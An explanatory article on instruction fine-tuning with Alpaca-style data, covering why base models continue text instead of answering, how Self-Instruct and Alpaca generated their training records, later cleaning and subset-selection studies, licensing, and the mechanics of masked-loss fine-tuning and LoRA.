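# Instruction fine-tuning on Alpaca-style data: how base language models are given chat behaviour, and what the training leaves unchanged

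## Base models, and why they do not answer questions

Instruction fine-tuning on Alpaca-style data turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. It is named after Alpaca, a model that a Stanford University group released in March 2023. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues report that they took Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and trained it for three hours on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers, all written by another language model. The resulting model behaved much like a commercial assistant of the time on short everyday requests.

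The LLaMA model used as the starting point was a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, with no later training to answer requests. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is −log p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The model uses the same prediction to write text. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Llama models take a sequence of words, predict the next one, and repeat the step on the lengthened text.

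The loss measures how well the model predicts the text of documents, not whether its predictions help anyone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call this objective misaligned because predicting what comes next on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

On the web, a sentence like "Suggest a name for a grey cat" (an invented example) often appears in a worksheet or a list of writing exercises. Given that sentence as a prompt, a base model might therefore continue with "Suggest a name for a lazy dog. Suggest a name for a green parrot. Suggest a name for a", and so on until the software cuts it off. An assistant would write "Ash would suit a grey cat" and stop, which is also a sensible continuation, but of a different kind of document.

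A base model given a question may write more questions instead of answering. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, might well write similar requests about climate change or the big bang. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model tries to guess a pattern as if the text came from a random web page. *Getting started with Llama 2 & 3*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, shows the same behaviour in the base version of Llama 2 7B. Asked for the capital of France, it produced questions about the capitals of other countries, while the chat version gave the answer.

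These are single examples, which may have been picked for effect. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 more systematically, giving it written instructions for 119 language tasks with 100 cases each. They scored the output with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Untuned GPT-3 scored 6.8, and the same model scored 39.9 after training on instructions and answers it had generated itself. Wang and colleagues found that the untuned model produced mostly irrelevant and repetitive text that continued past any sensible stopping point.

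The score of 6.8 probably understates GPT-3's ability. Wang and colleagues always took the most probable token, which encourages loops because once a phrase has occurred twice, a third occurrence becomes likely. They also set no stopping text, so a correct answer followed by a page of rambling would have scored badly too.

A base model often fails to stop after answering a question because it predicts how documents continue, and documents seldom end straight after one short answer. Programmers work around this by setting a hard limit on output length. A comment in OpenI's *example text completion*, a mirror of Meta's sample script for Llama 3, gives this reason for the limit: pre-trained models usually do not finish on their own.

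A base model can still answer a question. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, note that their largest model could follow basic instructions before any tuning. But base models do this unreliably, and the user has to make up for that through the wording of the prompt.

### Few-shot prompting

The simplest way to get an answer from a base model is to write the beginning of a text that the answer would naturally continue. A copy on GitHub of Meta's instructions for Llama 3 recommends this for the base models. For example, "The capital of France is" will work better than "What is the capital of France?" In few-shot prompting, the user puts worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. The prompt "Sea: mer. Bread: pain. Cheese:" leaves little doubt that the next word should be French. Zero-shot prompting describes the task without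 giving examples.

Examples in the prompt can help a base model a lot. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, Touvron and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 16.8% on exact match with a task description alone, 22.0% with five examples and 26.1% with 64. The examples were other questions, so they did not contain the facts being tested. Much of the gain must come from making the expected kind of answer clear, so a zero-shot score understates what a base model can do. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest that GPT-3's zero-shot results were weak because prompts without examples look unlike the text it trained on.

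Few-shot prompting is clumsy for ordinary users because somebody has to write the examples, and they take up part of the limited text that the model can read at once. It also closes only some of the gap to a tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues had people compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a tuned version of the same size. The judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time against plain GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

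### LLaMA-1 and Pythia

Two families of base models recur in research on Alpaca-style tuning. One is LLaMA-1, which Meta released in February 2023 in four sizes: 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B). The two smaller models were trained on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Touvron and colleagues wanted models that would need little computation to run. Training a small model for longer takes more computation at the start but less each time someone uses the model. Earlier research on how best to allocate training computation had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10B model, but they found that a 7B model was still improving after a trillion. They used only publicly available data. The 13B model beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor, which made it practical for university groups.

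The research group EleutherAI and its partners built Pythia to study how language models develop during training and how they change with size (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions. All the models in a version were trained on the same data in the same order, and the group published 154 snapshots of each model from during training. The models performed about as well as others of their size, although top performance was not the goal.

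Every Pythia model was trained on 299.9 billion tokens. At least one later paper wrongly gives the figure as a trillion. The error matters when comparing Pythia with LLaMA-7B, which was trained on more than three times as much text as the Pythia model nearest to it in size.

The date of the training text also matters. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and many conversations between people and AI assistants have since appeared on web pages. A base model trained on such pages could have picked up the assistant's manner before any tuning, and researchers would then wrongly attribute that manner to the tuning. Pythia avoids this problem because it was trained on the Pile, a collection published in 2020.

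At least 91% of LLaMA-1's training mixture predates ChatGPT, according to the figures in its paper. Web crawls from 2017 to 2020 make up 67%, and C4, a web collection published by 2020, makes up 15%. Book collections supply 4.5%, and Wikipedia copies from June to August 2022 supply another 4.5%. Touvron and colleagues give no dates for the remaining 9%, which is computer code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. But they estimate that developing the models took about five months, and they published in February 2023, so there was little time to include text written after ChatGPT's release.

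Pretraining text does include questions and answers. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 2% of the LLaMA-1 mixture, with the answers to each question sorted from best to worst. The model was therefore trained on many good answers, along with a great deal of other text.

### Instruction tuning before Alpaca

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. Instruction tuning is the case where the inputs are requests and the outputs are suitable answers. Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the term in 2021 with a model they named FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and tuned a 137B base model on the mixture. They tested it on whole types of task that they had held out of the training. FLAN beat zero-shot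 GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but the same tuning made models of 8B parameters and below worse on unseen tasks. T0, an 11B model that a separate group tuned in a similar way the same year, did improve.

To make InstructGPT in early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired contractors wrote, using about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank competing outputs and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

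The choice of training requests mattered as well. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, then compared these models and InstructGPT with their own supervised version. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons, the FLAN-trained model 30% and the T0-trained model 27%. This may be because about 46% of the customer prompts they sampled asked for a piece of writing and only 3.5% for classification, a staple of academic datasets. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Later research on Alpaca took up this interpretation. The small share makes it plausible but can't prove it.

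Touvron and colleagues at Meta also tried instruction tuning on LLaMA. In a single experiment, it raised the 65B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.4% to 68.9%.

### The Alpaca release

By early 2023 the method was known, but the best instruction-following models belonged to companies that did not release the weights. Taori and colleagues gave this as their reason for building Alpaca. These companies' models stated falsehoods, repeated stereotypes and produced toxic language, and academics could not study these faults properly without a comparable model of their own. Taori and colleagues used LLaMA as the base model and text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, to write the answers and most of the instructions.

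Alpaca's training data cost less than $500 in fees to OpenAI, and the training run, which took three hours on eight A100 processors, cost less than $100. The total of under $600 excludes the pretraining of the base model, LLaMA-7B. Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining took 82,432 processor-hours on the same type of chip, about 3,400 times the 24 used to tune Alpaca. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid for the base model and OpenAI for the model that wrote the answers.

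The Stanford group published the data and the training recipe and put a demo online, with a content filter and a hidden statistical watermark in the outputs. They barred commercial use because LLaMA's licence forbade it, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca had no adequate safety measures. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, and said it had mostly served its purpose.

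Alpaca's fine-tuning has only a supervised stage, but developers now treat supervised tuning as one stage among several. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the work into pre-training and a broad post-training stage. *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama pipeline that applies supervised tuning first, then refines the result with direct preference optimisation, which trains on ranked pairs of answers.

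### Tests of tuned models

Researchers measure the effects of tuning with a few standard tests. Touvron and colleagues ran four of the eight below on untuned LLaMA-7B, and it scored low.

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, for breadth of knowledge. LLaMA-7B scored 35.1%, where guessing would give 25%.
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words, most of which take several steps. LLaMA-7B solved 11.0%.
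- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average human rater.
- TyDiQA: factual questions in 11 languages with very different structures.
- HumanEval: short Python programming problems, where an answer counts if the program passes the tests. LLaMA-7B managed 10.5% with one attempt each.
- TruthfulQA: questions in 38 categories, designed to draw out common falsehoods. LLaMA-7B gave truthful answers to 33%.
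- ToxiGen: machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, which researchers use as prompts to see how often a model produces toxic text.
- AlpacaEval: 805 instructions, on which a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's. The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model.

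## How Alpaca-style data are made

Instruction tuning needs thousands of requests with suitable answers, and writing these by hand takes time and money. Wang and colleagues also argued that human writers mostly think up standard tasks from language-processing research, which cover only part of what users want. In their method, Self-Instruct, a language model writes nearly all the data, starting from a small number of human-written examples. For Alpaca, the Stanford group simplified this method and used a stronger model to write the data.

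### The Self-Instruct pipeline

A Self-Instruct task consists of an instruction and at least one instance, which pairs an input with the output a model should give. The input may be empty, and the same request can be divided between instruction and input in different ways. For example, "write an essay about school safety" can be a single instruction with an empty input, or the instruction can be "write an essay about the following topic" with "school safety" as the input.

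Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks with their labmates, each with one instance, and put them in a pool. To get new instructions, their program draws eight from the pool, six written by humans and two generated earlier by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list. Base models tend to continue a request with more requests, which makes them poor assistants but useful for this step.

The program then uses GPT-3 to identify which new instructions are classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". The prompt for this check contains 12 classification instructions and 19 others, all from the seed tasks.

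The check determines the order in which GPT-3 writes the parts of an instance. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the output, with complete examples from other tasks in the prompt. On classification tasks, this order produced lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, and a model trained on those could learn to answer "correct" every time. So for classification tasks, GPT-3 writes the possible labels first, then an input for each.

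The new instructions are then filtered, and each enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L compares two texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have m and n words and the series has L, the score is 2L/(m + n). It ranges from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts, and researchers often multiply it by 100.

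The invented instructions "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" have six and seven words and share five in the same order ("write a poem about the"). Their score is 10/13, or 0.77, so the program would reject whichever came second. "Compose some verses on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the first instruction but shares only "the" with it, so it scores 0.17 and would pass. The filter therefore does more to keep the wording varied than to keep the tasks varied.

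The program also drops instructions that are too long or too short, and those containing words like "image" or "graph", which usually indicate tasks a text model can't do. It removes duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that only repeat the input, but none of these rules checks whether an answer is right.

Using GPT-3, the pipeline produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks. Instructions averaged 16 words and outputs 19. To measure variety, Wang and colleagues looked for the main verb of each instruction and its object. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, made up only 14% of the set. This overstates the variety a little, because about half of the instructions had no verb-and-object pair to count.

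The quality of the data was more doubtful. One member of the group read 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were sound in only 54%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, and nobody outside the project checked the judgements. Wang and colleagues argue that the faulty records are still useful for training, since most have the right format or are partly correct. GPT-3's large improvement after training on the whole set, including the errors, gives this some support.

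### Alpaca's version

Stanford lists its changes to the pipeline in the notes to the Alpaca code. The details are in the generation script, which the group published on its GitHub account, tatsu-lab.

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the data | GPT-3, a base model | text-davinci-003, already tuned to follow instructions |
| Examples in the prompt for new tasks | 8 instructions, 2 of them machine-written | 3 complete seed tasks |
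| Classification check | Yes | No |
| Instances per instruction | 1.6 on average | 1 |
| Instructions kept | 52,445 | 52,002 |
| Instances with an input | 56% | About 40% |

Most of the saving comes from asking for many complete tasks at once. Self-Instruct makes separate requests for instructions, for the classification check and for instances. Alpaca's prompt presents three seed tasks as items 1 to 3 of a numbered list, and text-davinci-003 continues the list, writing the instruction, input and output of each new task together. On the script's default settings, a call gives at most 16 new tasks, although Stanford describes this as generating 20 instructions at once. The three seed tasks count towards the 20, and the script ends the list when item 20 begins.

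Alpaca's script takes its examples only from the seed tasks. In Self-Instruct, a badly worded machine-written instruction could serve as an example and influence later ones. Stanford also wrote a new prompt that specifies what the tasks should be like, including varied verbs and a mixture of questions and commands.

The script keeps the ROUGE-L limit of 0.7. It drops instructions with fewer than four words or more than 150, and any that contain one of 18 listed words and phrases, such as "video" or "go to". It also drops instructions that start with "Write a program". According to a comment in the code, the teacher model tended to add this phrase to existing instructions, which left it unclear whether the answer should be a program or the program's output.

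The bill of under $500 works out at less than one cent per record. In a preliminary comparison, Stanford found them much more diverse than the Self-Instruct data. Every record has the same three fields, and the input field is empty in about 60% of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, reprint this short example, which needs no input:

- instruction: Translate the phrase "Bonne chance" into English
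- input: (empty)
- output: Good luck.

### Learning from oneself and learning from a teacher

Self-Instruct fine-tuned GPT-3 on text that GPT-3 had written. The model could already answer instructions when the prompt included worked examples, and it wrote the training answers this way. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer without the examples. Humans contributed only the seed tasks, the prompts and the filters.

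Alpaca's training data came from a more capable model, so LLaMA-7B learned from answers it probably could not have written itself. Researchers call this knowledge distillation, which usually means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Wang and colleagues accept the term for Self-Instruct too, but note that the model there distils its knowledge into itself.

Self-Instruct also fine-tuned GPT-3 on outputs from a stronger teacher, text-davinci-003, while keeping the same generated instructions and inputs. In human ratings, this model did 10% better than the one trained on GPT-3's own outputs. The gain must come from the better outputs, since the tasks were the same.

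Alpaca's training data came from text-davinci-003, so Alpaca doesn't show that a small base model can learn to follow instructions from data it generates itself. Wang and colleagues suspected that Self-Instruct would work best with large models, because the data can only be as good as what the model can write. Distillation avoids this limit by using a stronger model's outputs, but the student model also picks up the teacher's tendencies. For example, Taori and colleagues note that Alpaca's answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's are short.

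### Errors and replacements

In tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, a datasheet for the release, the Stanford group acknowledges that some instructions may have no good answer. Chen and colleagues give examples. The output for an instruction to design a company logo is only a placeholder for an empty answer, and the output for an advertising poster is "No output required." The script kept both records because its list of banned words includes "picture" and "draw" but not "logo" or "poster". Another output, for a question about whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable."

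The script could also damage good answers. It uses the number 20 to mark the end of the list, so it stops wherever "20." occurs in the text, including at the end of a sentence that closes with the year 2020. It discards a last record that hits the length limit, but it would keep one cut short by this rule.

Volunteers soon began correcting errors in the Alpaca data. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, the engineer Gene Ruebsamen created the AlpacaDataCleaned project on 21 March 2023, and it was last updated in March 2026. SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned* lists hallucinations, merged instructions, empty outputs and wrong answers among the faults the project fixes.

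According to the project's description, *Cleaned Alpaca Dataset*, about 50,000 uncurated records were replaced with GPT-4 data on 8 April 2023. The name "cleaned Alpaca" can therefore refer to corrected text-davinci-003 answers or to a set that comes almost entirely from GPT-4. Anyone comparing experiments on it needs to know which version each one used.

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues at Microsoft kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had GPT-4 write one new answer to each. They also made a Chinese version by having ChatGPT translate the instructions and GPT-4 answer them in Chinese. The GPT-4 answers tend to be longer than the originals. Paid raters compared Alpaca with a LLaMA-7B model tuned on the English GPT-4 answers. For helpfulness, the model tuned on GPT-4 answers got 54% of the votes and Alpaca got 20%. Most votes on honesty and harmlessness were ties.

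New answers do not repair a bad instruction. A text model still can't design a logo, whichever model writes the reply.

### Choosing a subset

Another remedy is to throw most of the data away. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 records, 18% of the total, that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on this subset with Alpaca's training settings and called the resulting models AlpaGasus.

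With GPT-4 as the judge, AlpaGasus did better than models trained on all 52,002 records on each of four sets of test instructions. Three people who compared the 13B models on 160 prompts also preferred AlpaGasus, though less strongly. The majority favoured it 63 times and the full-data model 33 times, with 64 ties. Models trained on 9,229 randomly chosen records did worse than AlpaGasus, so the benefit came from the selection, not just from using less data.

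Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the Alpaca data are of low quality, but their scores do not support this. About 39,000 records, or three quarters of the data, scored at least 4.0. One answer that scored 4.0 was a reasonable comparison of commercial and investment banks, which lost a point for lack of detail. Another answer completed the proverb "An apple a day" with "Keeps doctor away" and got the full 5.0, although a word is missing. When they rated the GPT-4 answers in the same way, only 13,721 reached 4.5, so the grader was marking down many answers from the strongest model then available.

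The selection kept only 85 of the 718 records that mention common programming languages, a smaller share than it kept of the data as a whole, and AlpaGasus showed no advantage in writing code. The 7B model scored 38.8% on MMLU, against 40.9% for the model trained on all the data. It was ahead on three other benchmarks, but by less than a point on each.

Two variations suggest that the exact grader and criterion matter little. With Claude 2 as the grader, about 8,000 selected records were enough to beat the full set on three of the four test sets. When ChatGPT graded for helpfulness instead of accuracy, 2,000 records were enough for the same result.

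Selecting records by length, a much cruder rule, also works. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B, a successor to LLaMA-1, on the 1,000 Alpaca records with the longest answers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and by Google's PaLM 2, the resulting model did better than models trained on the full set or on the 1,000 records with the best ChatGPT scores. It also did better than a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples chosen or written by hand by researchers.

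Models that act as judges tend to favour long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length explained this result. They made the competing models generate at least 150 tokens, which made their answers about as long, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. Human raters who were told to ignore length preferred it to the full-data model in 71% of 425 comparisons. However, the advantage over LIMA disappeared when they used the 13B version of Llama 2.

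The two selections hardly overlap. ChatGPT gave most of the 1,000 longest records a score of 3.5, so Chen and colleagues' rule would have discarded them. Models tuned on either subset still beat those tuned on the full set, which makes it hard to say what "quality" means in this kind of data. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know which features of a training set matter most. Having GPT-3.5 Turbo review and rewrite the longest answers raised the tuned model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.2% to 6.0%.

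### Human-written alternatives

Dolly, a dataset from the software company Databricks, has about 15,000 prompts and responses, all written by people. Chen and colleagues put the number of contributors at more than 5,000. The requests range from brainstorming to summarising, and the style varies with the writer. One contributor answered a question about the first US president with just the name, while another planned a day in New Delhi in a long paragraph that named many restaurants and monuments.

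Human-written data were not uniformly better. Chen and colleagues ran the same filter on Dolly and kept only 2,996 of its 15,000 records, and LLaMA models tuned on those gave better answers than models tuned on the full set. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, their models trained on all of Dolly scored below those trained on all of Alpaca, at both 7B and 13B. Alpaca also has more than three times as many records and covers different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship.

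OpenAssistant Conversations, another crowdsourced collection from 2023, contains conversations with follow-up messages written by its contributors, whereas Alpaca and Dolly contain only single exchanges. Collecting data from people takes much more labour than buying a few hundred dollars' worth of calls to a teacher model, but it avoids copying the teacher's mistakes, and the builder isn't bound by the teacher's terms of use.

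### Licences

Alpaca's weights and data carry different restrictions. LLaMA's non-commercial licence covers Meta's weights, so it doesn't apply to a developer who trains some other base model on the Alpaca data. OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models covers the data, whatever the base model. The ban also applies to any subset of the data, because text-davinci-003 generated all the answers.

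The release documents list different licences for the data. Stanford lists CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, and adds that people should use models trained on the data only for research. The tatsu-lab datasheet lists ODC-By, which allows commercial use, but also includes a statement that nobody should use the data commercially to compete with OpenAI.

Peng and colleagues released their GPT-4 answers under CC BY-NC 4.0, again for research only. The AlpacaDataCleaned repository is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, even though nearly all its text came from OpenAI's models. A volunteer project probably cannot lift restrictions set by others, so a company that wants to sell a tuned model would be safer with data such as Dolly, which Databricks promoted as suitable for commercial use.

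## How the fine-tuning step works

Fine-tuning on Alpaca data uses the same prediction task and the same kind of loss as pretraining, but every training text has the same layout and only the answer counts towards the loss.

### From a record to a training text

One Alpaca record asks for an English translation of "Bonne chance". The Stanford Alpaca training script first puts this record into a prompt template, the fixed wording and markers placed around an instruction. The template opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task." and a second sentence that asks for a suitable response. It then has a heading for the instruction, the instruction itself and a heading for the response. Each heading is ordinary text made up of three hash signs, the word "Instruction" or "Response", and a colon.

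Records with an input use a slightly different template. Its first sentence includes the phrase "paired with an input that provides further context", and the input has its own heading between the instruction and the response.

The script adds the answer after the colon of the response heading, with no space or line break between them. It then adds an end-of-sequence token, a special token that a model produces when its answer is finished. In this case, "Good luck." and then the end token follow the response heading.

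Next, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. The script cuts off anything beyond 512 tokens. A longer record would lose the end of its answer and its end token, but most Alpaca answers are far too short for this to happen. The script then adds padding tokens to the shorter records in a group so that all have the same length.

### The loss mask

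The script uses a copy of the token numbers as targets. In this copy, it replaces every prompt and padding token with −100, a value that the training library ignores. This loss mask excludes those tokens from the training objective, so the model learns to predict only the answer tokens, including the end token.

With the mask, the loss for a text is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σⱼ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁; θ)

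Here θ stands for the model's parameters and tⱼ for the token at position j. p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁; θ) is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. The mask mⱼ is 1 for answer tokens, including the end token, and 0 for everything else. N is the number of positions where the mask is 1, and the logarithm is natural. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss without dividing by N.

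The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the training text, even where the model would have chosen a different word. This lets the software compute every position in a single pass. In use, the tuned model continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

The mask excludes the prompt from the loss, but the model still receives the prompt as input. The probability of "Good" depends on the instruction before that word, so training also changes how the model processes instructions. Training does not teach the model to write instructions, which a base model already tends to do.

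### A worked example

In this example, the answer is "Good luck" without the full stop, each word is one token, and the model starts with the invented probabilities below. In the last two columns, only the probability of the end token has changed.

| Target token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| luck | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
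| End token | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Mean | | 3.24 | | 0.97 |

In a short answer, most of the loss can come from the format. Base models seldom stop on their own, so a probability of 0.001 for the end token is plausible. Raising it to 0.9 cuts the mean loss by 70%, although the model has become no better at French. If the model instead became certain of both words and left the end token at 0.001, the mean would only fall to 2.30.

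The end token affects the mean loss much less in longer answers. In an answer of about 65 tokens, the typical length in Alpaca, the same improbable end token would add only about 0.1.

The end token's high loss also makes the training push on it look stronger than it is. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This gives 0.8 for "Good", 0.7 for "luck" and 0.999 for the end token, which are much closer together than the losses. But nearly every record has an end token, while very few have "luck" as the correct word, so the pushes towards stopping add up across the dataset. This is probably why a model can quickly learn to stop.

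### The update and its settings

After computing the loss, the software calculates the loss's gradient, which shows for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Alpaca's script uses the AdamW optimiser, which sets the size of each adjustment from running averages of the parameter's recent gradients and their squares.

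The later notes from Stanford Alpaca give these settings for the two models:

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Records per update (batch size) | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 512 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 |

The learning rate scales each parameter update. In the 7B run, it rises over the first 3% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. Weight decay, which would shrink the parameters towards zero, is off. A table in the first version of the notes listed weight decay as 1, but the training command beside it used 0.

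Stanford says it didn't test whether 128 is the best batch size. The script also holds back no records for checking progress, so training runs for the chosen number of epochs. These settings worked, but there may well be better ones.

### How much training this is

At 128 records per update, one pass through Alpaca's 52,002 records takes about 406 updates. The 7B model trains for three epochs, or about 1,219 updates, and the 13B model trains for five, or about 2,031.

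Counting the answer tokens requires an average length in tokens, but some published averages have no unit. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, report averages of 13.4 tokens for the instruction, 6.3 for the input (counting empty ones as zero) and 64.5 for the answer. Multiplying the sum of these averages by 52,002 records gives their total of nearly 4.4 million tokens, so the figures are consistent and exclude the template. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports a similar average of 60 tokens per answer, using a different tokeniser and leaving out the very shortest records.

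The answers average 64.5 tokens and total 3.35 million, or about 3.4 million with one end token per record. LLaMA-7B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as many. Training for three epochs brings the fine-tuning total to about 10 million, but the second and third epochs repeat the same answers.

The number of answer tokens per epoch varies considerably between dataset versions. Huerta-Enochian and Ko measured an average of 163 tokens per answer in AlpacaDataCleaned after the project had added GPT-4 answers. That makes about 8.4 million answer tokens per epoch, two and a half times as many as in the original, from almost the same number of records.

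### Memory and LoRA

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For each parameter, training stores four numbers of 4 bytes each: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Stanford therefore estimates that the 7B model, with 7 billion parameters, needs 112 GB. This estimate leaves out the memory for intermediate results, but it already exceeds the 80 GB on one A100 processor, so Stanford's command spreads the model over four.

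LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The rank r is small, often 16 or so. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original.

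The attention matrices in LLaMA-7B, which control how information moves between tokens, are 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million entries each. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of that. Only the entries in B and A need gradients and running averages. According to Stanford's notes, the total memory needed is about 28 GB, the size of one copy of the parameters at 4 bytes each. Storing the fixed weights at 2 bytes each, as is common, would halve this to 14 GB.

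*alpaca-lora-7b*, an early LoRA version of Alpaca, is an adapter for LLaMA-7B by a developer called tloen. It has rank 16 and covers four attention matrices per layer, for a total of about 17 million trainable parameters. The developer used a learning rate of 0.0003, 15 times Stanford's, and trained for up to ten epochs on the cleaned data. Comparing this model with the original Alpaca therefore tests several changes at once, not just LoRA.

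Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on how it is used. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and finding the best learning rate separately for each case. On small and medium instruction datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning, but it needed about ten times the learning rate and had to be applied to all the weight matrices, especially the feed-forward ones between attention steps. Adapters on attention alone did worse, even with as many parameters. Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning.

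*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2023 study with similar results on LLaMA-7B. Adapters on two attention matrices per layer fell short of full tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. LoRA could therefore probably have done better than tloen's attention-only adapter. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full tuning's improvement over the base model.

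Programming and mathematics are harder for LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 100,000 instruction pairs, and separately on about 20 billion tokens of plain text. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full tuning in both cases on Llama-2-7B. Rank 256 matched full tuning on the instruction pairs but not on the plain text. Alpaca has 3.4 million answer tokens, mostly responding to general requests, and is much more like the datasets on which LoRA does well.

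Models with a similar loss can still behave differently. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full tuning does and keeps the model closer to what it learned in pretraining. The choice of method could therefore affect what a researcher finds about the effects of Alpaca-style data.

### Training on the instruction as well

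Masking the prompt is a convention that not every program follows. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.alpaca dataset* documentation says that, by default, the prompt counts towards the loss for Alpaca data. Two people could therefore train the same model on the same records but optimise different objectives.

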